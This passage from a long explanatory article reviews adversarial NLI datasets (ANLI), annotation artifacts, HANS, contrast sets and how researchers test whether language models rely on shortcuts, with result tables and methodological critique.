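| 3 | Several copies of RoBERTa | The same, plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides, an older NLI dataset | 100,459 / 1,200 / 1,200 |

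FEVER is a dataset of factual claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. The RoBERTa copies in rounds 2 and 3 differed in their random starting values, and the system picked one copy at random for each attempt. Bartolo and colleagues suggested the same safeguard for their own experiment.

### How many successes held up

| Round | Fooling rate before checks (%) | Fooling rate confirmed by verifiers (%) | Share of apparent successes confirmed (%) | Mean attempts per confirmed success | Mean time per confirmed success (s) |
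|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68 | 18.33 | 62 | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | 16.59 | 8.07 | 49 | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | 17.47 | 8.60 | 49 | 6.4 | 284 |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.79 | 6.92 | 47 | 7.4 | 337 |

In rounds 2 and 3, verifiers confirmed only about half of the apparent successes. Confirmed successes had fallen by more than half since round 1, while unconfirmed ones fell less, from 11.4% of all attempts in round 1 to 8.5% in round 2 and 8.9% in round 3. The unconfirmed share will rise whenever a model improves and writers keep making mistakes at roughly the same rate, so an unchecked fooling rate is more misleading for a strong model than for a weak one.

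The three confirmed rates are not directly comparable. Between rounds 1 and 2, the model changed and the limit on attempts doubled from five to ten. A writer who failed five times on a passage could now add up to five more failures to the count, which lowers the rate. Round 3 is harder to compare with round 2 because its texts were much more varied. Its overall rate was slightly higher even though the model had more training data. On Wikipedia passages, the only kind used in both rounds, the confirmed rate fell from 8.07% to 6.92%. For the other texts in round 3, it works out at about 9%.

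### Training on the three rounds

Nie and colleagues trained several models on different combinations of the data. XLNet, in the last row, is another pre-trained network from 2019. Figures are percentages correct on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, which uses the matched development set. Guessing would give about 33% in every column.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
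|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| BERT: the same, plus rounds 1–3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa: the same, plus FEVER and round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa: the same, plus round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa: the same, plus round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
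| XLNet: all of the above | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 | 89.6 |

BERT scored zero on round 1 because the test contains only examples it got wrong. RoBERTa's scores of 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3 are more informative, because an example had to fool only one copy of the model and another copy could have got it right. Both scores were still well below chance, and Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers had found weaknesses common to this type of model.

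Adding a round's training data raised RoBERTa's score on that round's test by about 25 points and hardly changed its scores on SNLI and MultiNLI. RoBERTa beats BERT by four or five points on MultiNLI but had no advantage over it on rounds 2 and 3, which were written to fool RoBERTa. As in "Beat the AI", writing a test to fool one model puts that model at a disadvantage in comparisons with others.

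Adding ANLI also makes the training set larger, so Nie and colleagues compared training sets of equal size. They trained RoBERTa on a sample of SNLI and MultiNLI, then replaced part of that sample with the same number of ANLI examples. On the development sets, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on round 1, from 26.1% to 42.9% on round 2 and from 27.1% to 42.0% on round 3. SNLI accuracy went from 92.5% to 92.3% and matched MultiNLI accuracy from 89.8% to 90.3%.

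Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn more from each adversarial example than from each ordinary one. The result does rule out dataset size as the explanation, but the ANLI examples also used the same kinds of passage as the tests, mostly long extracts from Wikipedia, while SNLI's premises are captions. The experiment had no control group writing hypotheses for these passages without a model present, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the adversarial writing. A later twenty-round experiment did include such a control.

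Another comparison used equal amounts of confirmed model errors and unverified examples as training data. The confirmed errors were much more useful, and in the later rounds a model trained on the unverified examples did no better than chance. The small confirmed part of the training set may therefore account for much of its value.

Nie and colleagues also tested the models on examples that ANLI's writers had not helped write. One test was the hard subset of SNLI that Gururangan and colleagues had isolated. The others were "stress tests", which used program-generated examples focused on a single difficulty, such as antonyms or spelling errors. Nie and colleagues first did some tuning of the models on each test's development set.

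| Test | RoBERTa without ANLI (%) | RoBERTa with ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard part of SNLI | 84.5 | 84.7 |
| Antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Length | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Spelling errors | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Training on ANLI clearly improved RoBERTa only on antonyms and numerical reasoning, though the ANLI paper describes the data as particularly useful for negation and word overlap too. The numerical reasoning score rose by more than 18 points, which makes sense because the ANLI writers often used numbers. Scores on the other tests were nearly the same with and without ANLI.

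### Answering without the premise

SNLI and MultiNLI had turned out to be partly solvable from the hypothesis alone, so Nie and colleagues ran the same check on ANLI.

| RoBERTa's training data | What it sees | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | Hypothesis only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 62.0 |
| ANLI | Hypothesis only | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 51.9 |
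| All datasets | Hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |
| All datasets | Premise and hypothesis | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

Including the premise in the input added 24 points in round 1, but only 2.6 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. With test sets of 1,000 and 1,200 examples, those last two gains could be due to chance.

Nie and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the later tests are so hard that a strong model can do no better than guess from the hypothesis. To check whether poor training data might be the cause instead, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone. It scored 86.3% on MultiNLI, about the same as BERT trained on nearly six times as many ordinary examples, so a model can learn inference from the ANLI training data.

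The test's difficulty can explain why the premise helped so little, but not why a model without the premise scored 46.3%. If the hypotheses held no clue to their labels, that model would score about 33% however hard the test was. On 1,000 examples, a 13-point excess is far too large to be luck. Nie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses, and suggest that contradictions may contain more negation. However, they call the result only slightly above chance.

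In the table, a model that had learned only the artifacts of SNLI and MultiNLI scored at or below chance on ANLI. This is expected, because hypotheses that followed the old patterns would seldom have fooled a model trained on them. A model trained on ANLI's hypotheses scored well above chance, which suggests that the writers had replaced the old artifacts with new ones, a problem Quoref also had.

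Some writers contributed only to the test set. Before any training on ANLI, BERT scored 19.8% on the whole test set and 19.9% on these writers' examples, so their examples were no harder for it. After training on all three rounds, it scored 50.5% and 46.3% respectively. RoBERTa's scores rose from 31.1% and 31.4% to 53.7% and 49.7%. The gap of about four points appeared only after training, which suggests that the models had learned some habits of the writers they trained on, although Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible.

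More recent work confirms that the artifacts exist and are weaker than in older datasets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It scored 42.0% to 43.1% on the three ANLI rounds, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI. They also deleted every noun from the examples and measured how much of each system's advantage over guessing remained. Systems that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of it on MultiNLI but 14% to 29% on ANLI.

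Their results without a premise are less clear. GPT-4o kept 26% of its advantage on MultiNLI and 37% on ANLI, but artifacts might not be the only reason it did. Most ANLI premises in the first two rounds come from Wikipedia, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found text from more than 70% of them in a public collection of training data for language models. A model may have learned from its training data whether a statement about a politician or a film is true.

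ANLI's later rounds were thus difficult and still contained some artifacts. RoBERTa's 48.9% accuracy on round 2 is little evidence that it used the premise at all.

### The kinds of inference that fooled models

For *Adversarial NLI*, an expert categorised 500 development examples from each round by the kind of inference they required. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) extended this to all 3,200 development examples. A linguist spent several hundred hours annotating them, using a set of 40 tags and applying a tag only if it mattered to the example's label. The tags fall into five main groups, and an example can belong to several.

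| Kind of inference | What it involves | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Quantities, dates, ages, counting | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Basic | Word meanings, negation, comparison, idioms | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Reference | Working out whom or what a name or pronoun refers to | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Tricky | Wordplay, changed word order, implied meaning | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
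| Reasoning | Outside facts and judgements of what is plausible | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |

The examples most often required knowledge that neither the premise nor the hypothesis states. In a news story from round 3, a motorcyclist collides with a lamppost, and the hypothesis is that the lamppost was stationary. The model labeled the pair neutral, but the correct label is entailment because lampposts don't move.

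Numerical examples became rarer over the rounds. The smaller sample in *Adversarial NLI* shows an even steeper decline, from 38% to 32% and then 10%. Williams and colleagues suggest that the round 2 model had improved on numbers after training on round 1, so writers turned to other tactics. That may explain the small drop between the first two rounds, which used the same kind of text. The large drop in round 3 is probably due more to the new sources. Numbers mattered in 39.7% of examples based on Wikipedia, whose articles tend to open with dates, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to guides and 3.5% for fiction.

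These shares are approximate. When a second linguist tagged 200 of the examples, the two linguists agreed on 92% of decisions about the main groups, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Williams and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave the correct label. Reference was the hardest group overall, followed by the tricky and reasoning groups. The round 3 RoBERTa ensemble gave the correct label an average probability of 0.55 on Wikipedia examples and between 0.22 and 0.26 on each of the other sources. Williams and colleagues take this as a sign that the type of text matters a great deal, but the comparison is weak evidence of which texts are harder. All the other sources appear only in round 3, whose examples people wrote specifically to fool that ensemble, while most of the Wikipedia examples come from earlier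 rounds.

Some of the "errors" depend on a debatable label. One story says that Greg gave a survey all the information he felt comfortable sharing. The hypothesis is "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing." The writer and both verifiers called this a contradiction, because "some" normally suggests "not all". The model chose entailment, which is logically correct, since anyone who gave all of it also gave some.

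Other labels have become wrong over time. A round 2 passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the hypothesis says that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The entailment label was correct in 2019, but the hypothesis has been false since 2020. The linguist disagreed with the label in about 2% to 3% of examples per round and thought roughly another 3% could reasonably have more than one label.

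### Scores from GPT-3 to 2026

According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 scored not much above chance on ANLI despite its 175 billion parameters. Later models did much better. The scores in the table are unweighted averages over the three test sets. Those for T5-3B and PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, come from HyperAI's *Natural Language Inference On Anli Test*, a leaderboard compiled from published papers.

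| Model | Average accuracy (%) | How it was tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 55.7 | After training on ANLI | Nie and colleagues |
| PaLM 2-L | 67.9 | One worked example in the prompt | HyperAI |
| T5-3B | 76.4 | Prompted for explanations | HyperAI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 | No examples, reasoning switched off | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 | No examples, reasoning switched off | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
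| GPT-4o | 71.4 | No examples | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 | No examples, reasoning switched off | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9 | With reasoning, on a subset of the test | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |

The last five scores date from November 2026 and come from a single prompt that asked for a one-word answer. This set-up partly determined the order of the models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is unlikely to be so much worse at inference than Qwen, a 27-billion-parameter model, since it scored 88.5% on another inference test in the same study, only about three points below Qwen.

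Most other recent results are for round 3 alone. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models before any instruction training. None exceeded 70% accuracy on the development set, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and all of them did poorly without worked examples in the prompt. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) found a similar pattern in six open models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families. With the best choice of worked examples, macro-F1 (the average of F1 over the three labels) ranged from about 50 for the smallest models to 67 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. These scores are not directly comparable with accuracy.

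Researchers still use ANLI to compare methods. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, converted each premise and hypothesis into a list of simple relations, such as "child AtLocation outdoors". They added a third list of related facts from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, and trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model on the three lists without the original text. It scored 48.0% on round 2 and 44.9% on round 3, almost exactly RoBERTa's results from 2019. The same model trained on the original text scored 9 to 14 points higher, depending on the round. The gap was only 1.9 points on the older SNLI, so the loss of information was much easier to detect with ANLI.

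Whether ANLI still separates the best models depends on what counts as separation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone seems able to reach. Their index compares the best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best $s_5$:

$$S = \exp\left(-R^2\right), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}$$

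SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. It is deliberately large because it uses the square root of the number of test examples rather than the number itself. An index near 1 means the top models have similar scores. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results, the best score is 77.9% and the fifth-best, from OLMo 3 32B, is 61.6%. With 3,200 test examples, SE is about 0.085, $R$ is about 1.9 and the index is about 0.03, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as low saturation.

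So ANLI distinguishes between the models researchers have recently tested on it. But the index is meant for the best current models, and none of these studies tested the strongest systems of late 2026. Grok 4.7 was also the only model tested that reasoned before answering.

A model that scores 78% may have less room to improve than the score suggests. The closest figure to a human score in *Adversarial NLI* is the rate at which individual verifiers agreed with the writer's label, which was between 83.9% and 86.1% in each round. To score much higher than that, a model would have to match the writers' labels on examples like Greg's survey and the age of *Toolbox Murders*.

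## What a fooled model shows about shortcuts

BiDAF and RoBERTa both scored well on ordinary tests, but BiDAF wrongly answered "Jeff Dean", and RoBERTa failed to infer that a lamppost was stationary. Researchers have often concluded from such failures that the good scores came from shortcuts.

1. The model scores well on an ordinary test.
2. It fails when someone changes an example without changing the right answer, or writes a new example that people find easy.
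3. Its failures follow a surface cue, such as words shared by the question and an irrelevant sentence.
4. Therefore its successes also rested on that cue.

The first premise is seldom disputed. Supporting the second requires a human control, which Jia and Liang ran but most tests of large language models lack. Supporting the third requires predicting which examples the model will get wrong. The step from the premises to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because the model fails and succeeds on different examples.

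"Rested on that cue" can also mean several things, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | Experiment that supports it |
|---|---|
| The dataset permits a shortcut | Train a model on part of the input and see whether it beats guessing |
| The model uses the shortcut | Test the full model on examples where the cue points to a wrong answer, or edit only the cue |
| The model can do nothing else | Train the model on examples that contradict the cue and see whether it still fails |

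The hypothesis-only scores on ANLI support only the claim that the dataset permits a shortcut. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude from GSM-NoOp that models match patterns and do not reason formally. This comes close to saying that models can only match patterns, which is much harder to establish.

### Removing the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the idea of the hypothesis-only test to question answering. In one version of the data, they made the questions useless by pairing each passage with a random question. In another, they made the passages useless by replacing the text with gibberish that had the possible answers scattered through it. They trained models on each version. Each row of the table compares versions of a single type of model.

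| Dataset | Task | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Fill a gap in the sentence after a 20-sentence extract | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Who-did-What | Supply a name missing from a news sentence, using another article | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | Supply an anonymized name missing from a news summary | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
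| SQuAD | Find the answer in a passage | 79.1 F1 | 4.0 F1 | 14.8 F1 |

A model that wasn't given the story did slightly better at filling in prepositions than one that was. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, whose text is generated from templates, models scored above 50% without being given the question. On another task, a model scored 91% without the passage, compared with 93% for the model given the full input.

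AddSent exposed a shortcut in SQuAD that depends on words shared by the question and the passage. Kaushik and Lipton later called SQuAD unusually carefully designed because models given only the question or only the passage failed on it. Those tests could not reveal the shortcut, since a model needs both the question and the passage to use it.

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) designed an artificial dataset in which the premise and the hypothesis each contain a code word, and only the two words together reveal the label. A model given both the premise and the hypothesis can label every example correctly without understanding anything, while a model given just one can only guess.

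SNLI itself contains a milder case. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the examples the first model had missed. In one example, adding "camera" to the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" changed the model's answer from entailment to contradiction, the correct label. The most similar training examples included captions of children smiling at a camera.

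*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a high score on partial input shows that a cue exists, not that models use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the model to a person who learns a task from examples with giveaway cues. Without the context, the person would have to use the cues, but with it they might learn the task properly.

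To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger chose examples that a simple model or a partial-input model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the context to change the correct label. One SNLI hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, she is riding the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

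RoBERTa averaged 73% on the 300 edited SNLI examples. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept the old labels and scored close to zero, so RoBERTa was clearly using the premise. However, it had scored 91% on the ordinary test, and it got only 42% right when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Debatable labels may explain some of the drop, but the "they don't" in the paper's title is too strong.

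### HANS and word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) predicted the errors NLI models would make before testing them. They suspected that the models treat a hypothesis as entailed when all its words appear in the premise. They named this rule the lexical overlap heuristic and tested for it along with two narrower versions.

| Heuristic: the premise entails… | Example where it fails | MultiNLI training examples that support it | That contradict it |
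|---|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

McCoy and colleagues' dataset, HANS, has 30,000 examples built from 30 templates. Every hypothesis overlaps with its premise in one of these ways, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. McCoy and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

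"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT and ESIM. All four were nearly always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise. When it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI, got 0% on examples that swapped subject and object.

People found HANS harder than MultiNLI too. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study, and three linguists averaged 97%. Some of the sentences resemble ones known to confuse readers. In an earlier experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes, unlike the models', did not follow word overlap. When someone objects that people also make mistakes,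 this kind of comparison is a better answer than overall accuracy.

Another objection is that HANS contains odd sentences, such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker", and that a model's failure on unfamiliar input may not explain its success on familiar input. But McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions, and HANS also contains ordinary sentences, such as those about doctors visiting a lawyer. The evidence that BERT used the cue on these ordinary sentences is good.

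Complete overlap occurs in 2,419 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples, or 0.6%. If the test set is similar, a rule based on complete overlap can explain very little of BERT's 84% score. A looser rule, that entailment is more likely when more words are shared, could have helped on many more examples.

*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the HANS examples with full word overlap and no entailment. After the researchers trained it to discount shortcuts that their program had found in the data, it scored 83.7% on MultiNLI and 54.3% on those HANS examples, though the HANS score varied a great deal between training runs. BERT now relied much less on word overlap, but its MultiNLI score had fallen by less than a point. Unless it had found some other shortcut, it did not need word overlap for most of its correct answers on MultiNLI.

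### Could the model have learned otherwise?

MultiNLI has few training examples that would teach a model not to rely on the overlap rule. Of the 261 that contradict it, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second rule about negation. That leaves 128 examples, about one in 3,000, to show that overlap is not enough. BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, since it did well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects.

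McCoy and colleagues therefore added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to the training data. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. The exception was Decomposable Attention, which receives no information about word order, so it still could not solve the HANS examples that depend on order. Its MultiNLI score fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. BERT was capable of solving those examples, but its original training had not taught it to.

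*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) turned this check into a general method. A researcher trains a model briefly on a small sample of the difficult examples, then tests it on both the original and the difficult test sets. If it does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails on the difficult examples, the weakness is in the model. If it gets worse on the original test set, the two datasets conflict, for instance because one has artifacts that the other lacks.

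A model can also succeed after retraining because it has learned the new templates, as BiDAF did when Jia and Liang retrained it on distractors. McCoy and colleagues tested for this by leaving some templates out of the added data. BERT learned to handle some of the missing templates, such as sentences that begin with "certainly" or "probably". But it scored 0% on passive sentences that entailed the hypothesis, probably because every passive example in the added data was labeled non-entailment. On an independent set of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), retraining helped a lot with short sentences but only a little with long ones.

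### Contrast sets

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) divides such tests into two kinds. Invariance tests, like AddSent, change something that should not affect the answer. Sensitivity tests make the smallest change that should alter the answer.

Contrast sets are sensitivity tests. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made them for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Researchers who knew each dataset well edited items from its test set by hand, usually so that the right answer changed. Because the edits are small, most of the original cues remain and now point to the wrong answer. The editors worked without a model in the loop to avoid tailoring the examples to one model's quirks. In the table, consistency is the share of sets in which the model got the original and every edited version right. The other figures are accuracy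 or F1, depending on the dataset.

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Consistency (%) | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | – | – |
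| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
| English grammar (parsing) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | – | – |

The researchers themselves served as the human test-takers, answering examples that others had edited. On Quoref, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so part of the model's loss may come from the edited questions being harder. No human scores are available for DROP, which had the largest model loss of the ten datasets.

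The parsing result comes close to identifying the cue the model used, which a lower score on edited examples doesn't do. The parser had to decide which word a prepositional phrase modifies. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders" the phrase modifies "talks", and in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it modifies "demanded". If the parser's errors on the two versions were independent, it would get both right about 30% of the time. It did so only 17.3% of the time, as expected if it usually attached "with" to the same word regardless of what came next. On IMDb, independent errors would give 79%, very close to the actual 77.8%.

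On DROP, Gardner and colleagues recorded what each edit had changed. Questions about which event came first usually mention the events in the order they appear in the passage, and edits to the order of events broke that pattern. The model scored 47.3 F1 on those edits and 67.5 on edits that added a reasoning step. Gardner and colleagues stress that such tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can reveal a fault but cannot show that a model has none.

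### Which correlations count as shortcuts?

All these experiments assume that one can tell a shortcut from a legitimate cue. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, took an extreme position. They argued that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. In what they call a competency problem, no feature $x_i$ gives any information about the label $y$ by itself. With $|Y|$ possible labels, this means

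$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|}$$

Film reviews containing the word "amazing" are mostly positive, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. On one view, the correlation reflects how often reviewers use certain phrases, and a test of understanding should remove it.

They also showed why real datasets will not meet this standard. Suppose a writer is equally likely to think of a positive or a negative sentence with "amazing" in it, but discards a negative one with probability $r$ and starts again. The positive share of the sentences that remain is

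$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r = 0.1$, this is 52.6%. A standard test divides the deviation from 50% by its typical size under chance, $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ occurrences. The result is 0.5 with 100 occurrences, which is unremarkable, and 5.3 with 10,000, which is far beyond what chance would produce. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect, and presumably easier for a model to learn.

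In SNLI, the test flagged many common words that lean slightly toward one label, including "for" and "to" (neutral) and "there" and "near" (entailment). Gardner and colleagues then gave single-word inputs to a relative of BERT trained on SNLI. Strongly flagged words raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with words that leaned least. The model had evidently learned these leanings, but single-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

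Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that such correlations are not all alike. If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" will predict praise. Changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't affect the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a complaint.

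A word can also matter to the label when it is equally common in positive and negative examples. Suppose half of all praise uses "was great" and half uses "wasn't disappointing", while complaints are split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't great". No single word predicts the label, but swapping any one for its opposite reverses it. Real text will almost never have this exact balance, so Eisenstein concludes that researchers need knowledge of the task to identify which correlations are harmful.

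Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to balancing datasets as a remedy for shortcuts. Their toy training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels, but a model can still memorize the four pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing pairs of words, then triples and so on, eventually leaves nothing to learn. They add that default assumptions are useful. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader should assume this when given no other information.

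Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for judging what a failure shows. If every single-word correlation counts as spurious, nearly every trained model uses spurious cues, and we learn little from finding another. "Pizza" is a shortcut in the ordinary sense because it predicts the answer without helping to make it right. "Amazing" does help to make the answer right, though a model that relied on it alone would sometimes be wrong. Negation in NLI is a mixed case because the writers' habits made "not" a giveaway for contradiction, but adding it to a hypothesis also changes the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such mixed cases are the more common kind in language tasks.

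### Shortcuts in large language models

HANS is still hard for small language models. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 with one billion parameters scored 52.3%. Random guessing would score about the same, so that figure alone can't show whether the model relies on word overlap.

Most recent work on larger models uses multiple-choice tests with the questions removed. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

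With BERT, such a result would have pointed to an artifact. Large language models can also succeed by inferring the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC. In some, the model used crude cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. In others, it guessed the question and answered it. When this led to the right option, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it led to a wrong one. The models may have seen some of the questions in training, and written reasoning does not always reliably show how a model reached its answer. Even so, inferring a question from its options requires some of the knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

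*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking benchmarks, therefore reports a shortcut only if models find the answer from the options alone and infer a different question from the real one. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) uses another method to separate knowledge from artifacts in questions about images. It trains a text-only model on part of the test set and measures how much its score on the rest improves. Learning patterns specific to the benchmark would raise the score, but general knowledge would not, because the model would already have it. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the gain was close to zero.

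Models also use the answer options when they can see the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models did much better when they could reason after seeing the options than when they had to write their own answers. In *From Small to Large* (November 2026), removing the options from medical exam questions lowered the accuracy of twelve models by 31.3 percentage points on average. Shortcuts don't explain all of that loss, because options also make clear what kind of answer the examiner wants, and people too find it easier to recognize an answer than to produce one.

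Removing the images from medical questions can have little effect on a model's accuracy. In *NeuroQA* (2026), Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept 70% to 99% of their accuracy without the images.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, planted a shortcut to see whether language models would learn it. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on facts from Wikipedia, and gave each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own grammatical pattern. The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly in the pattern they had learned, but only 40% to 51% when the same facts appeared in the pattern for another kind. The 13-billion-parameter model did no better than the 1-billion-parameter one.

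This shows that fine-tuning can teach a model such a shortcut, but not how often ordinary training does. Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models and got mixed results. On a test of sentiment in tweets, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when they used a pattern from another subject. On an NLI test, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

### Tracing a cue inside the model

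Failures on chosen examples are indirect evidence of how a model reaches its answers. Researchers can now also examine the model's internal computations, usually by activation patching. They run the model on a prompt with the cue and on the same prompt without it. Then they repeat the first run, replacing one component's output with its output from the second. If the model's answer changes back to the one it gave without the cue, that component helped the cue affect the answer.

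*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) applied patching to a text classifier that had learned to use certain actors' names as a shortcut to the label. The shortcut depended mainly on the first of the network's MLP layers, which store learned associations, and on a few attention heads (components that move information between words) near the output. One of these heads gave more weight to the shortcut names than to random names.

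*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes similar findings for language models. In one study, some neurons linked the first item in a chain of facts directly to the last. In another, models treated arithmetic operations as if their order made no difference. This worked on problems with a fixed layout but failed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

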